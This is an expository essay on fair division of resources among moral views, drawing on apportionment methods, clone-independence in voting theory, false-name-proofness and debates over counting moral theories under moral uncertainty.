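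The most natural method gives each party the whole-number part of its exact share, then gives the remaining seats to the parties with the largest fractions left over. But this method can give a party fewer seats when the total number of seats increases. In 1881, it would have given Alabama 8 seats in a House of Representatives with 299 members but only 7 in a House with 300. Balinski and Young therefore concentrate on divisor methods, which divide every party's votes by the same number, chosen so that the rounded results add up to the right total. Jefferson's method rounds every result down and Adams's rounds every result up (Tufts University, 2018), while Webster's rounds to the nearest whole number.

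Suppose the three views share ten seats. If the religious tradition counts as one party, the exact shares are 5, 4 and 1, and all three methods allocate those numbers of seats. If its denominations of 200, 150 and 50 members count separately, the methods give different results.

| Method | Religious seats as one tradition | Religious seats as three denominations |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson (rounds down) | 4 | 3 |
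| Adams (rounds up) | 4 | 5 |
| Webster (rounds to nearest) | 4 | 4 |

Balinski and Young prove that Jefferson's method is the only divisor method that encourages coalitions (two parties never lose seats by merging) and never gives a party less than its exact share rounded down. They also prove that Adams's method, also called "smallest divisors", is the only divisor method that encourages schisms and never gives a party more than its exact share rounded up. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (2020) lists the same limits for the two methods under their usual names. The mathematician Sainte-Laguë claimed without proof that Webster's method favours neither mergers nor schisms, which is true here.

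Adams's method rewards splitting, as a floor does, because it gives every party one seat, however few its votes, before any party gets a second. Jefferson's method gives the denomination of 50 no seats on its own, so the denomination has a reason to stay with the others, as it would under a minimum size. Balinski and Young think encouraging parties to merge is usually good for political stability. Merging is less obviously good for moral views, because people with an unusual outlook might have to give up what is distinctive about it to get a seat.

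Balinski and Young show that under all of these methods, two parties that merge end up within one seat of their separate total. One seat becomes a negligible share of the total as the resource is divided more finely, and so does the reward for splitting. Under the equal-share rule, the reward is a fraction of the whole that stays the same however finely the resource is divided.

A lottery avoids rounding. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* proposes one for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to allocate things that she cannot divide. Each item is allocated by a random draw in which a theory's chance of winning equals her credence in it. The same method works with headcount. If the environmentalists have a 10% chance of winning each of the ten seats, they can expect one seat on average, and no group can change its average by splitting or merging. The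 drawback is that the result depends on luck, and the environmentalists have about a 35% chance of getting no seat.

### Dividing by credence

The property-rights paper is about one person's uncertainty, but it uses the same arithmetic as headcount. It splits the donor J's money 60 to 40 by treating each of her two theories as the imaginary owner of part of it. The owners may trade or sign contracts, but in her case they have nothing to offer each other.

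Suppose J realises that the theory favouring global health, in which she has 60% credence, has two versions, one that counts lives saved and one that counts years of life. She has 35% credence in the first and 25% in the second. Each version gets its own share, but the two shares still total 60%, because the probabilities of rival possibilities add up. Splitting a theory therefore doesn't change its total share under the proportional rule, for the same reason that splitting a debt of 60 into debts of 35 and 25 doesn't change what the creditor receives.

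This holds only if J keeps her total credence the same when she draws the distinction. Psychologists have found that people often assign a possibility more total probability once they see it broken down into parts. If J raised her total to 70% merely because she had two versions to think about, the theory would gain by splitting, but because of a mistake in her reasoning rather than a fault in the rule.

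Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a similar approach but point out that proportional shares can be wasteful. In one of their cases, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. She could fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births or a contraception programme that leads to two fewer. If she splits her money between them, the effects cancel out. Mosquito nets that protect children from malaria have some value under both theories, so Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should spend everything on those. They reach this answer by imagining representatives of the two theories bargaining with each other.

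Bargaining could bring back the reward for splitting, since the number of parties often affects the result. The property-rights paper suggests a method that partly avoids this. Each imaginary owner ranks the possible deals, and her satisfaction with a deal is the fraction of all deals that she likes no better than that one. The method then picks the deal that makes the least satisfied owner as satisfied as possible. If one owner becomes two with identical rankings, both are equally satisfied with every deal, so the result stays the same. But if their rankings differ even slightly, the second owner's satisfaction also counts, with as much weight as that of an owner who started with far more. Under this method, a theory's credence affects the bargain only through what its owner could do without a deal.

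A society could also divide resources according to the average of everyone's credences. Dividing by headcount is the special case in which each person is certain of one view. Suppose each of the 500 utilitarians in the example has 20% credence in the environmental ethic. Together they count as 100 more adherents to it, so the environmentalists' share rises from 10 units to 20 and the utilitarians' falls from 50 to 40. Averaging helps views that many people take seriously but few fully accept. It is still immune to splitting for the same reason as before, provided people report their credences honestly.

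### Who counts as an adherent

Dividing shares by headcount removes the need to decide how many views there are, but each view's share then depends on how many people hold it, which is not always clear. Some people belong to a religion on paper but no longer believe in it, and others follow two traditions at once. Averaging people's credences handles the second group better than the first, because it depends on people knowing and admitting what they believe.

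The rule also rewards growth. With 100 units and 1,000 people, each person adds a tenth of a unit to the share of the view they hold, so a view's adherents can gain by spending up to about that much to recruit someone who would otherwise hold another view. Views whose adherents have many children also gain, though slowly. Under the equal-share rule, recruits and children don't change a view's share unless the view needs them to reach a minimum size.

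Digital minds, meaning people or AI systems who exist as software, would make this much more serious, because they could copy themselves. Suppose that shares are divided by headcount, and that one of the 500 utilitarians is a digital mind who makes 1,000 copies of herself. There are now 1,500 utilitarians among 2,000 people, and their share rises from 50 units to 75. The religious tradition falls from 40 units to 20 and the environmentalists from 10 to 5. The theorem about proportional division shows that splitting cannot raise a group's share under headcount, but it doesn't rule out gains from copying, because it assumes that the pieces of a claim add up to the original, and each copy adds a whole new claim. Under the equal-share rule without a minimum size, copying would not raise the utilitarians' share, but splitting could.

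One remedy is to count only people who exist on a fixed date, but this excludes children born later as well as copies. Another is to make copies share the original's claim, so that each of the 1,001 identical utilitarians counts as 1/1,001 of a person. Together they still count as one person, so copying brings no reward.

However, copies may live apart for decades and come to disagree. A copy who converted to the environmental ethic would count as about a thousandth of an adherent, while a child who grew up to hold it would count as a whole one. Anyone who defends that difference needs a test for when two minds count as one person. Comparing their beliefs is not enough, since two strangers can agree about everything and still be two people.

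## Near-identical candidates in voting theory

Voting theorists have a test for which candidates are separate, and it might work for moral views too. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or level with any member. Voters can disagree about which clone is best. The test uses only the ballots, so nobody has to judge how alike the candidates' policies are.

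Tideman's first example is his own election as class treasurer at age 12. A girl named Michelle was also running, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, the two girls were clones, and either would have beaten him 23 to 13 if the other had not run.

### Clones under plurality and the Borda count

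Under plurality voting, each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B. If a clone of A also runs and the 60 voters split evenly, A and the clone get 30 votes each and B wins with 40. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, give the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. A Republican who had lost his party's primary ran as an independent. He and the official Republican together received nearly 60% of the vote, but the Democrat won.

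The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below them on each ballot. With only A and B running, A wins by 60 points to 40. If B′, a clone that everyone ranks just below B, also runs, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, and B beats A by 140 points to 120.

| Ballots | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters: A, B, B′ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 voters: B, B′, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
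| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, although 60 voters still prefer A. The clone widens B's lead over A on the 40 ballots that favour B and leaves A's lead unchanged on the other 60.

Berker and colleagues call plurality "clone-negative" and the Borda count "clone-positive". The equal-share rule is also clone-positive, since each additional near-identical version of a view increases that view's total share. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2010) shows that under plurality, a campaign manager can elect any candidate with at least one first-place vote by cloning the rivals, if the rivals' supporters split their votes thinly enough among the clones. Under the Borda count, cloning can elect any candidate unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate.

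### Rules that are independent of clones

A voting rule is "independent of clones" if removing a clone from the ballot never changes whether the set of clones wins, or whether any particular outsider wins. Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found that only two met this condition. One was the alternative vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. When a clone is eliminated, its votes transfer to the other clones, so the set loses no votes. But the alternative vote can reject a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head, and a candidate can lose because some voters ranked them higher. The other rule, GOCHA, declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat one another in a circle.

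Tideman therefore proposed a new rule, ranked pairs. It compares each pair of candidates head to head and sorts the results by size of majority. Starting with the largest majority, it ranks the winner of each comparison above the loser, skipping any result that contradicts those already accepted. The candidate at the top of the final ranking wins.

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives this example with 12 voters, using different letters. P and P′ are clones.

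| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | P, P′, Q, R |
| 2 | P′, P, Q, R |
| 4 | Q, R, P′, P |
| 3 | R, P′, P, Q |

Q beats R by 9 votes to 3, and P′ beats P by the same margin. P and P′ each beat Q by 8 to 4, while R beats each of them by 7 to 5. Ranked pairs first puts Q above R and P′ above P, then puts P and P′ above Q. R's victories over P and P′ contradict this ranking, so the rule skips those victories, and P′ wins. P would have won in the same way if P′ hadn't run. Under plurality, Q wins with 4 votes, but P would win with 5 if P′ withdrew.

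Tideman proved that ranked pairs is independent of clones when there are no ties of certain kinds, but could not settle whether it always is. In *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, Zavist and Tideman (1989) found a counterexample with nine voters and seven candidates, in which ten head-to-head contests have the same margin and one candidate can win a tie only if a rival's clone is on the ballot. They fixed the problem by using one voter's ranking to order tied pairs, which gives that voter more influence than the others.

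Ties for first place raise a problem much closer to equal shares. Suppose P, P′ and Q tie, and a lottery gives each the same chance. The P camp then has a two-thirds chance of winning, whereas it would have a one-half chance if it had nominated only P. This is the equal-share rule with probabilities in place of units, and Tideman noted that it would reward nominating clones. His remedy was to pick a voter at random and elect whichever tied candidate that voter ranks highest. Nominating clones then gives no advantage, but each camp's chance equals its fraction of the voters, which is the headcount rule.

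### Composition consistency

Independence of clones protects a group of clones as a whole but doesn't ensure that the right member wins. In the example with 12 voters, the alternative vote eliminates P′ first and R second, and P then beats Q by 8 to 4, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer P′ to P.

Composition consistency, a stricter condition that Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996, deals with this. A voting rule can be applied in two steps, first choosing among the sets of clones, with each set treated as a single candidate, and then choosing among the members of the winning set. The rule is composition-consistent if this always gives the same winner as applying it to all the candidates at once. Berker and colleagues (2025) prove that every composition-consistent rule is also independent of clones, but that the reverse is false. The alternative vote and several other clone-independent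 rules fail, while ranked pairs passes if one fixed voter breaks the ties. Berker and colleagues also show how to convert any rule that treats all candidates alike into a composition-consistent one, by applying it first to the largest sets of clones and then to the smaller sets inside each winning set.

The same condition also works as a test for rules that divide resources. In the example with 1,000 people, the headcount rule passes because the religious denominations get 20, 15 and 5 units whether they claim separately or divide their tradition's 40. The equal-share rule fails because each denomination gets 11.1 units if the tradition claims as one view and divides its share equally, but 20 if the denominations claim separately and all five claimants get equal shares.

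Berker and colleagues also use clone sets to measure how far apart two candidates are. The distance is the number of candidates in the smallest clone set that contains both, minus one, where the full list of candidates also counts as a clone set. P and P′ are at distance 1. P and Q are at distance 3, because the only clone set that contains both is the full list of four. As with ordinary distances, the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, because two clone sets that share a member combine into a clone set. If the smallest clone set containing A and B has 3 members, and the smallest containing B and C has 4, then all three candidates are in a clone set of at most 6. The distance from A to C is then at most 5, the sum of the other two distances.

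The paper uses this measure to study whether candidates should drop out. If each candidate wants the winner to be as close to them as possible, nobody does better by withdrawing under any clone-independent rule. Composition-consistent rules allow a procedure that makes this obvious to the candidates, because they don't have to say whether they are running until their own closest group has won.

The distance is an awkward measure of how much moral views differ because it counts names. If a third clone of P joins the ballot, the distance from P to Q rises from 3 to 4, though neither has changed. A scheme that gave larger shares to more distant views would have to measure distance differently, or it would again reward cloning.

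### Clone sets inside clone sets

One set of rankings can contain several clone sets, some inside others. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences*, give an example with four candidates and three voters. The first voter ranks them a, b, c, d; the second b, d, c, a; and the third a, b, d, c. Every voter ranks c and d next to each other, so they are clones. Every voter also ranks b, c and d consecutively in some order, so those three are clones as well. If a were utilitarianism, b Islam, c Catholicism and d Protestantism, the smaller set would be Christianity and the larger one monotheism.

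The rankings support both groupings equally well, but the shares of 100 units depend on which one is used.

| Grouping | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| c and d share a portion | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| b, c and d share a portion equally | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| b, c and d share a portion, and c and d share half of it | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

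Utilitarianism's share is twice as large in the last two rows as in the first. Utilitarians would presumably argue that monotheism is one view, while Catholics and Protestants would presumably argue that there are four.

Clone sets can also overlap. Suppose half the people rank three views in the order X, Y, Z, and the other half rank them in reverse. Nobody ranks another view between X and Y, or between Y and Z, so each pair is a clone set. If X and Y share a portion, Z gets 50 units and X and Y get 25 each. If Y and Z share one instead, X gets 50 and Y and Z get 25 each.

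This kind of overlap is also a problem for some voting rules. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that produces a full ranking and treats all voters alike can be composition-consistent, and the case of X, Y and Z shows why. With two opposed voters, any such rule must declare a tie between any two candidates. Grouping X with Y then allows Z, X, Y as a final ranking but not X, Z, Y. Grouping Y with Z allows X, Z, Y but not Z, X, Y. A composition-consistent rule would have to give the same rankings under both groupings.

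Elkind and colleagues prove that every pattern of clone sets is built from two basic ones. In the "string of sausages", the candidates stand in a line and every unbroken stretch of the line is a clone set, as with X, Y and Z. In the "fat sausage", the only clone sets are the single candidates and the full list. These patterns can be nested, so a tree can represent the whole structure. They point out that their axioms describe clone structures rather than prescribe them, and nothing in the tree marks one level as the right one.

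Sometimes the right level seems clear anyway. Slinko (2013), in *Can We Win the Clone War?*, imagines a couple choosing between five rental cars. The husband ranks both manual cars above all three automatics, and the wife does the opposite, so the question is whether to rent a manual or an automatic. But this is clear only because most people care more about the gearbox than the colour. The rankings don't show how much anyone cares, and a couple who cared mainly about colour could rank the cars the same way. The denominations and their rivals would disagree about whether the difference between Catholicism and Protestantism is more like a difference in gearbox or in colour.

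### Treating moral views as candidates

To apply the test to moral views, one could ask all 1,000 people in the example to rank every view on the list. Two views would count as one if everyone ranked them next to each other. This handles the simplest kind of splitting well. If the Northern and Southern Utilitarians differ only in name, nobody has a sincere reason to rank another view between them, so they get one share.

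However, one person can undo this. Suppose the list also includes the religious tradition and the environmental ethic, and the two utilitarian groups are the only clones. The utilitarian groups then have 16.7 units each, or 33.3 together. If a single utilitarian ranks the environmental ethic between the two utilitarian views, all four views count separately and the utilitarians have 50 units. Any of the 500 could do this, and nobody else could reverse it. In effect, any group that wants to split can veto being grouped, so insincere rankings would soon bring back the race to split.

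Sincere rankings would cause trouble too. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, notes that perfect clones are unlikely in large elections, because some voters always have unusual preferences. Tideman objected to any voting rule that first finds clones and then removes all but one of each set, because a small change in the ballots can suddenly change the result. A looser test, which counted views as clones if *nearly* everyone ranked them together, would take more than one person to break, but it would still have a threshold where a small change in the rankings could change the result.

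The test can also group views that have little in common. Suppose the utilitarians and the religious people all rank the environmental ethic last, and the environmentalists rank it first. Nobody ranks it between the other two views, so utilitarianism and the religion are clones and share one portion. The environmentalists' share rises from 33.3 units to 50 because everyone else likes their view least. On a longer list, if a view is ranked first by its adherents and last by everyone else, all the other views form one set of clones.

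Zavist and Tideman recognised that the test can mislead in this way. Their case for it depends on treating candidates as points in a space of attributes. If two candidates are at the same point, no voter will rank anyone between them. But two distant candidates may also be next to each other in every ranking because no voter happens to have preferences that would separate them. With few views on the list, this could happen often, and adding one more view could separate two former clones.

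A more basic difficulty is that moral views are claimants as well as options. An election has one winner, and a voter whose favourite is unavailable may be nearly as happy with a clone. When resources are divided, each claimant spends its own share. Two denominations would be clones if the members of each ranked the other's faith second and everyone else ranked the two together. But each might still regard the other's worship as a serious error and get little or nothing from money spent on it. The fact that each denomination prefers the other to utilitarianism does not mean the two could share a budget.

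### Voters with several names

Voting theory has a parallel condition for voters who pretend to be several people. Neveling and Rothe (2020), in *The Complexity of Cloning Candidates in Multiwinner Elections*, credit Conitzer with introducing this manipulation as the cloning of voters instead of candidates. He was concerned with anonymous settings such as the internet, where people may be able to vote more than once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) calls a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody gains by casting the same vote several times, and "strongly false-name-proof" if nobody gains by casting several votes that may differ.

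These conditions exclude most ways of counting votes. The same paper describes a result by Fioravanti and Massó about rules for choosing a set of objects when voters' preferences are of a restricted kind. If a rule is false-name-proof, never rewards dishonest voting and can produce every possible set, then each object needs either just one vote or everyone's vote to be chosen. With any threshold in between, someone could change the result by voting again.

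False-name-proofness, when applied to adherents, favours the equal-share rule, because a digital mind who copies herself increases her view's share only if shares depend on headcount. The headcount rule does better when the views themselves are split.

Of the two conditions, false-name-proofness fits equal shares better, because the rule treats views much as an election treats voters. Each view gets one share, as each voter gets one ballot, so listing one view under three names is like letting one person vote three times. Independence of clones fits less well because it concerns the options people choose between, and here nobody is choosing between the views.

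But a false-name-proof version of equal shares would be very wasteful if whoever divides the resource could see only the number of names. Suppose each of n names receives s(n) units. A view with one name must not gain by taking a second, so 2 × s(n + 1) can be at most s(n). Each additional name must therefore cut everyone's portion at least in half. If a single name gets 100 units, three names can get at most 25 units each, which leaves 25 unused. Ten names can get at most about 0.2 units each, or 2 units in total, which leaves about 98 unused.

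Avoiding this waste requires some way of checking who is behind each name. For people, a passport might be enough. For moral views, the closest equivalent is to check whether one organisation controls several claimants. That would catch the Northern and Southern Utilitarians if they had the same leaders, and it would leave denominations that had really separated with a share each. It would also give two shares to two utilitarian societies that had reached the same doctrine independently in different countries. A supporter of equal shares who thinks the share belongs to the view, not to the organisation, would want those societies to have one share between them, which would require comparing what they believe.

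## What counts as one moral theory under moral uncertainty

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have already had to compare what people believe, because one of their decision rules, My Favourite Theory, gives different answers depending on how many theories a person distinguishes. The rule tells someone who is unsure between several moral theories to act on the one she finds most credible. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their chosen theory requires.

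The rule is appealing partly because it never compares how much is at stake under different theories. Such comparisons require an exchange rate between the theories' units of value, and most moral theories don't specify one. For example, total utilitarianism measures an outcome by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism by the average. In a population of ten billion, a change that adds a billion units to the sum adds only a tenth of a unit to the average. If one unit of each counted equally, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence on anyone's choices, but any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

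My Favourite Theory needs only a list of theories and a credence for each. It works like a plurality election in which the theories are the candidates and one person's credences are the votes, so similar theories can split the vote, as the two Republicans did in Oregon in 1934.

### Sophie and the subtle distinction

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show this with the case of Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist theory, which forbids it because some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. Sophie then learns of a subtle distinction that splits her utilitarian theory into two, each with 30% of her credence. Non-consequentialism is now her favourite, at 40%, so under My Favourite Theory she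 must not kill. Yet her credence that killing is right is still 60%, since both utilitarian theories require it.

More study could reverse the answer again. If Sophie found that non-consequentialism also comes in two versions and gave each 20%, the utilitarian versions would again have the highest probability, at 30% each. What she should do would depend on which distinctions she happened to have read about.

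The two utilitarian versions would also be tied, and ties need their own rule. Suppose a man is split evenly between a radical anti-abortion view and a pro-choice view. If he may follow either one whenever he likes, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. To prevent this, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory at length in 2014, let a person follow a tied theory only if he has not violated it more recently than the others. The sabotage violates the pro-choice view, so he cannot follow that view the next day. Gustafsson and Torpman also let the next most credible theory decide when the favourite permits every option. Neither change helps Sophie, because her problem is how many theories she has.

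### The fine-grained principle

Gustafsson and Torpman's solution to Sophie's problem was a principle for counting theories, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Fine-Grained Individuation. It treats two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things.

This way of counting gives Sophie a definite answer. If she is certain that the two utilitarian theories will never disagree about any choice she faces, they count as one theory with 60% credence, and she should kill. If she thinks they might disagree about one unrelated choice thirty years from now, they count as two theories with 30% each, and she should not kill. The count is no longer arbitrary, but whether she should kill now depends on an unrelated choice.

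In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) treats a theory as something that ranks the options in every possible decision situation, so two theories are distinct even if they disagree only about one case that nobody will ever face. Gustafsson and Torpman count only the situations that a particular person might face, so theories that disagree only about how to allocate donated kidneys could count as two theories for a surgeon and one for a bus driver.

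The principle also ignores people's reasons for holding a theory. One person might be a hedonistic utilitarian because of an unusual reading of scripture, and another because of an unusual theory of human desires. If their moral theories always prescribe the same acts, they count as one. This makes sense for someone deciding what to do. It would be more controversial if a church and a secular society were each claiming a share of some resource, even though they would spend it in the same way.

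### Tracy's 99 theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the principle leaves most people with a favourite theory that they barely believe. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, distributed unequally, and a slightly smaller one, distributed equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. But she isn't sure how much more they matter, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions. All of them favour the equal distribution here, though they disagree in a few rare cases.

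To see how the versions could agree here and differ elsewhere, suppose that a person's wellbeing, w, contributes w^a to the value of an outcome. With a = 1 this is utilitarianism, and smaller values of a give more priority to the worse off. The table shows what equal level of wellbeing for two people would be as good as 90 for one and 10 for the other.

| Exponent a | Equal amount that is as good as 90 and 10 |
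|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9 each |
| 0.5 | 40 each |
| 0.9 | 48.1 each |
| 1 (utilitarianism) | 50 each |

If Tracy's 98 versions have exponents between 0.1 and 0.9, they all prefer 49 each to 90 and 10, while utilitarianism prefers 90 and 10 because the total is 100 instead of 98. But if the equal distribution gave 42 each, versions with exponents near 0.1 would still choose it and versions near 0.9 would not. Tracy cannot be certain that she will never face a choice on which the versions disagree, so under the fine-grained principle she has 99 theories. Utilitarianism is her favourite, with twice the credence of any other, so she must choose 90 and 10 over 49 each despite being 98% sure that this is wrong.

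Dividing prioritarianism more finely makes the problem worse. If she had 9,998 versions at 0.01% each, utilitarianism would win with 0.02%. If she spread her credence in prioritarianism smoothly over every exponent between 0.1 and 0.9, each exact version would have zero credence, and utilitarianism would win with any credence above zero.

Many people could be in Tracy's position. Someone may be 99% confident in ordinary morality but unsure exactly how wrong it is to break a promise, or whether her duties to her children are twice or five times as strong as her duties to strangers. She then gives each complete version of ordinary morality less than 1% credence, so if she puts the remaining 1% in classical utilitarianism, it could decide everything she does.

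Utilitarians and prioritarians share many unsettled questions, such as what counts as pleasure, and a shared question divides both sides equally. If four accounts of wellbeing were equally credible, utilitarianism's 2% would be split among four theories at 0.5% each, and each prioritarian version would be split into four at 0.25% each. Each utilitarian theory would still have a larger share than each prioritarian one, because prioritarians must answer one more question.

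Relaxing the principle to require only near-certainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Tracy ignores any chance of disagreement below 1%, and each version of prioritarianism has a 0.5% chance of ever disagreeing with the next one in a choice she faces. Each version then counts as the same theory as its neighbour. But the chance that the first and last versions will disagree could be as high as 97 × 0.5% = 48.5%, in which case those two would count as different theories. Requiring certainty avoids this, because someone who is certain that P always agrees with Q, and Q with R, must be certain that P always agrees with R.

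### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson argues that the objection from Tracy's case must rest on one of two ideas, and that neither undermines My Favourite Theory. The first is a rival rule, My Favourite Option, which says that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. This rule can lead to cyclical choices. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among three theories, which rank X, Y and Z as follows.

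| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | X | Y | Z |
| T2 | Y | Z | X |
| T3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three theories prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If she starts with Z, she will pay a small fee to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z. She ends up with Z again but has paid three fees, which all three theories regard as a loss. Philosophers call this a value pump.

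The second idea is that the 98 versions of prioritarianism should be grouped together. If so, Gustafsson says, there must be a favoured way of individuating theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it.

He also considers a weaker objection, that a theory with minuscule credence should never decide what someone does. He thinks this is only a milder form of My Favourite Option and has the same flaw. An example with 100 theories, each with 1% credence, supports him. Suppose 100 options form a circle, and each theory ranks a different option first and the rest in order around the circle. Every option is then better than the next one according to 99 of the 100 theories. Even someone who swaps only when she is 99% sure that the swap is an improvement can end up back at her original option, having paid a fee for each swap.

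This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace My Favourite Theory with My Favourite Option, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think people should maximise expected choiceworthiness instead. This means multiplying the value of each option under each theory by the credence in that theory, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. They concede that their full account can produce circular preferences across different choices, but say that whether this leads people to make worse sequences of choices depends on how far people should plan ahead.

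However, they can't calculate expected choiceworthiness in Tracy's case, because they grant Gustafsson and Torpman's assumption that nobody can compare stakes across theories. Without such comparisons, it is hard to see why the equal distribution is the obvious choice, except that 98% of her credence favours it. That reason is very close to the idea that Gustafsson says leads to value pumps, so this part of his reply has some force.

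The claim that the critics already have a principle of individuation is less convincing. A person can be sure that 98 theories belong together without having a rule that covers other cases, just as she can recognise a heap of sand without knowing how many grains make a heap. My Favourite Theory needs a rule that covers every case because it must apply to Sophie as well as Tracy.

It is also not clear that the 98 versions belong together. In the table of exponents, the equal amount for the version with an exponent of 0.9 is 48.1, which is 1.9 below utilitarianism's 50 and 16.2 above the 31.9 of the version at 0.1. This version would belong with utilitarianism if theories were grouped by how close their verdicts are, but with the other prioritarian versions if they were grouped by what their supporters call themselves. Tracy's case looks clear only because all 98 versions share a name and happen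 to agree about this choice. Grouping theories by their agreement about the choice at hand would be the same as My Favourite Option.

Even if the critics had a principle, the reply would save My Favourite Theory by giving up the fine-grained principle, since any principle that groups the 98 versions together must be coarser. Gustafsson would then need a new principle, but he does not state one.

He offers one argument for keeping the fine-grained principle. Prioritarianism loses because its exponent is arbitrary, and arbitrariness is a weakness, so a bias against it may be justified. But Tracy has presumably already considered this weakness and still has 98% credence in prioritarianism, so counting it again when she chooses between theories would penalise prioritarianism twice.

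Gustafsson no longer accepts My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to counting. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You can then take a risky option, worth 5 according to the theory you now favour and 1 according to the other, or a safe option worth 4 according to both. Under My Favourite Theory, you should take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so the expected value of this plan according to that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than 4. The same is true of the second theory, so the plan is worse than always playing safe according to both. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid comparing stakes have the same defect.

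### Ways to avoid counting theories

My Favourite Option at least solves the problems of Sophie and Tracy. The rule adds up the credence in the theories that support each option, so dividing a theory changes nothing if its versions support the same option. Sophie is 60% sure that killing is right however many kinds of utilitarianism she distinguishes, and Tracy is 98% sure that she should choose the equal distribution.

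However, the problem can return when versions disagree about details. Take the donor J again, with 35% and 25% credence in her two global health theories and 40% in the one that favours future generations. If a different charity is best under each theory, the charity for future generations is the most likely to be best, because J's 60% credence that her money should go to global health is split between two charities. J would have to decide whether "give to global health" is one option or two, which is as hard as deciding whether the theories behind it are one or two.

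My Favourite Option also ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill's thesis describes a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to matter as much as humans' or not at all.

| Option | Value if chimpanzees don't matter | Value if they matter as much as humans | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
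| Give all of the drug to the man | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split it, almost curing the man and half curing the chimpanzees | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Give all of it to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

My Favourite Option rules out splitting the drug, because splitting is not the best option under either theory. Yet splitting seems clearly the most sensible thing to do, and maximising expected value recommends it. Maximising expected value doesn't depend on how Susan counts theories either, because dividing a theory into two versions that assign the same values leaves the averages unchanged. But it requires both theories' values to be in the same units, and it is often unclear how to convert them.

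Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for classes of moral theories that share enough principles to be compared with one another. For example, one theory might value only pleasure, and another both pleasure and beauty. If they agree about how good a given pleasure is, that pleasure can serve as a common unit. Gustafsson describes Tarsney's variant of My Favourite Theory, in which a person groups the theories she can compare with one another into classes, then does what the most credible class as a whole recommends. If Tracy could compare her 98 prioritarian theories with one another but not with utilitarianism, they would form a class with 98% of her credence, and she would choose the equal distribution. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that if she couldn't compare any of the 99 theories, each would be a class of its own, and she would be back to following utilitarianism.

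Comparability is also a poor guide to which views should share a portion of resources. A theory that counts animal suffering and one that doesn't could agree about everything that affects only humans. That would make them comparable and put them in one class, although their adherents would want to spend the money very differently. Whether two theories belong to the same class could also depend on which other theories are included. A theory that values only pleasure has nothing in common with one that values only beauty, but each shares something with a theory that values both, and including that third theory makes it possible to compare the other two.

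Jennifer Rose Carr (2020) proposed handling moral uncertainty without theories. As Aboodi explains in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), a person who follows her approach divides her credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is, then picks the option with the highest expected value. Aboodi agrees that this works if all the hypotheses use the same unit, but argues that leaving out theories doesn't guarantee that they do. He imagines someone who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. If this person finds one formula by Ross and another by Singer for the value of each option, he no longer has to think about their theories, but he still has no reason to believe that a unit in one formula equals a unit in the other.

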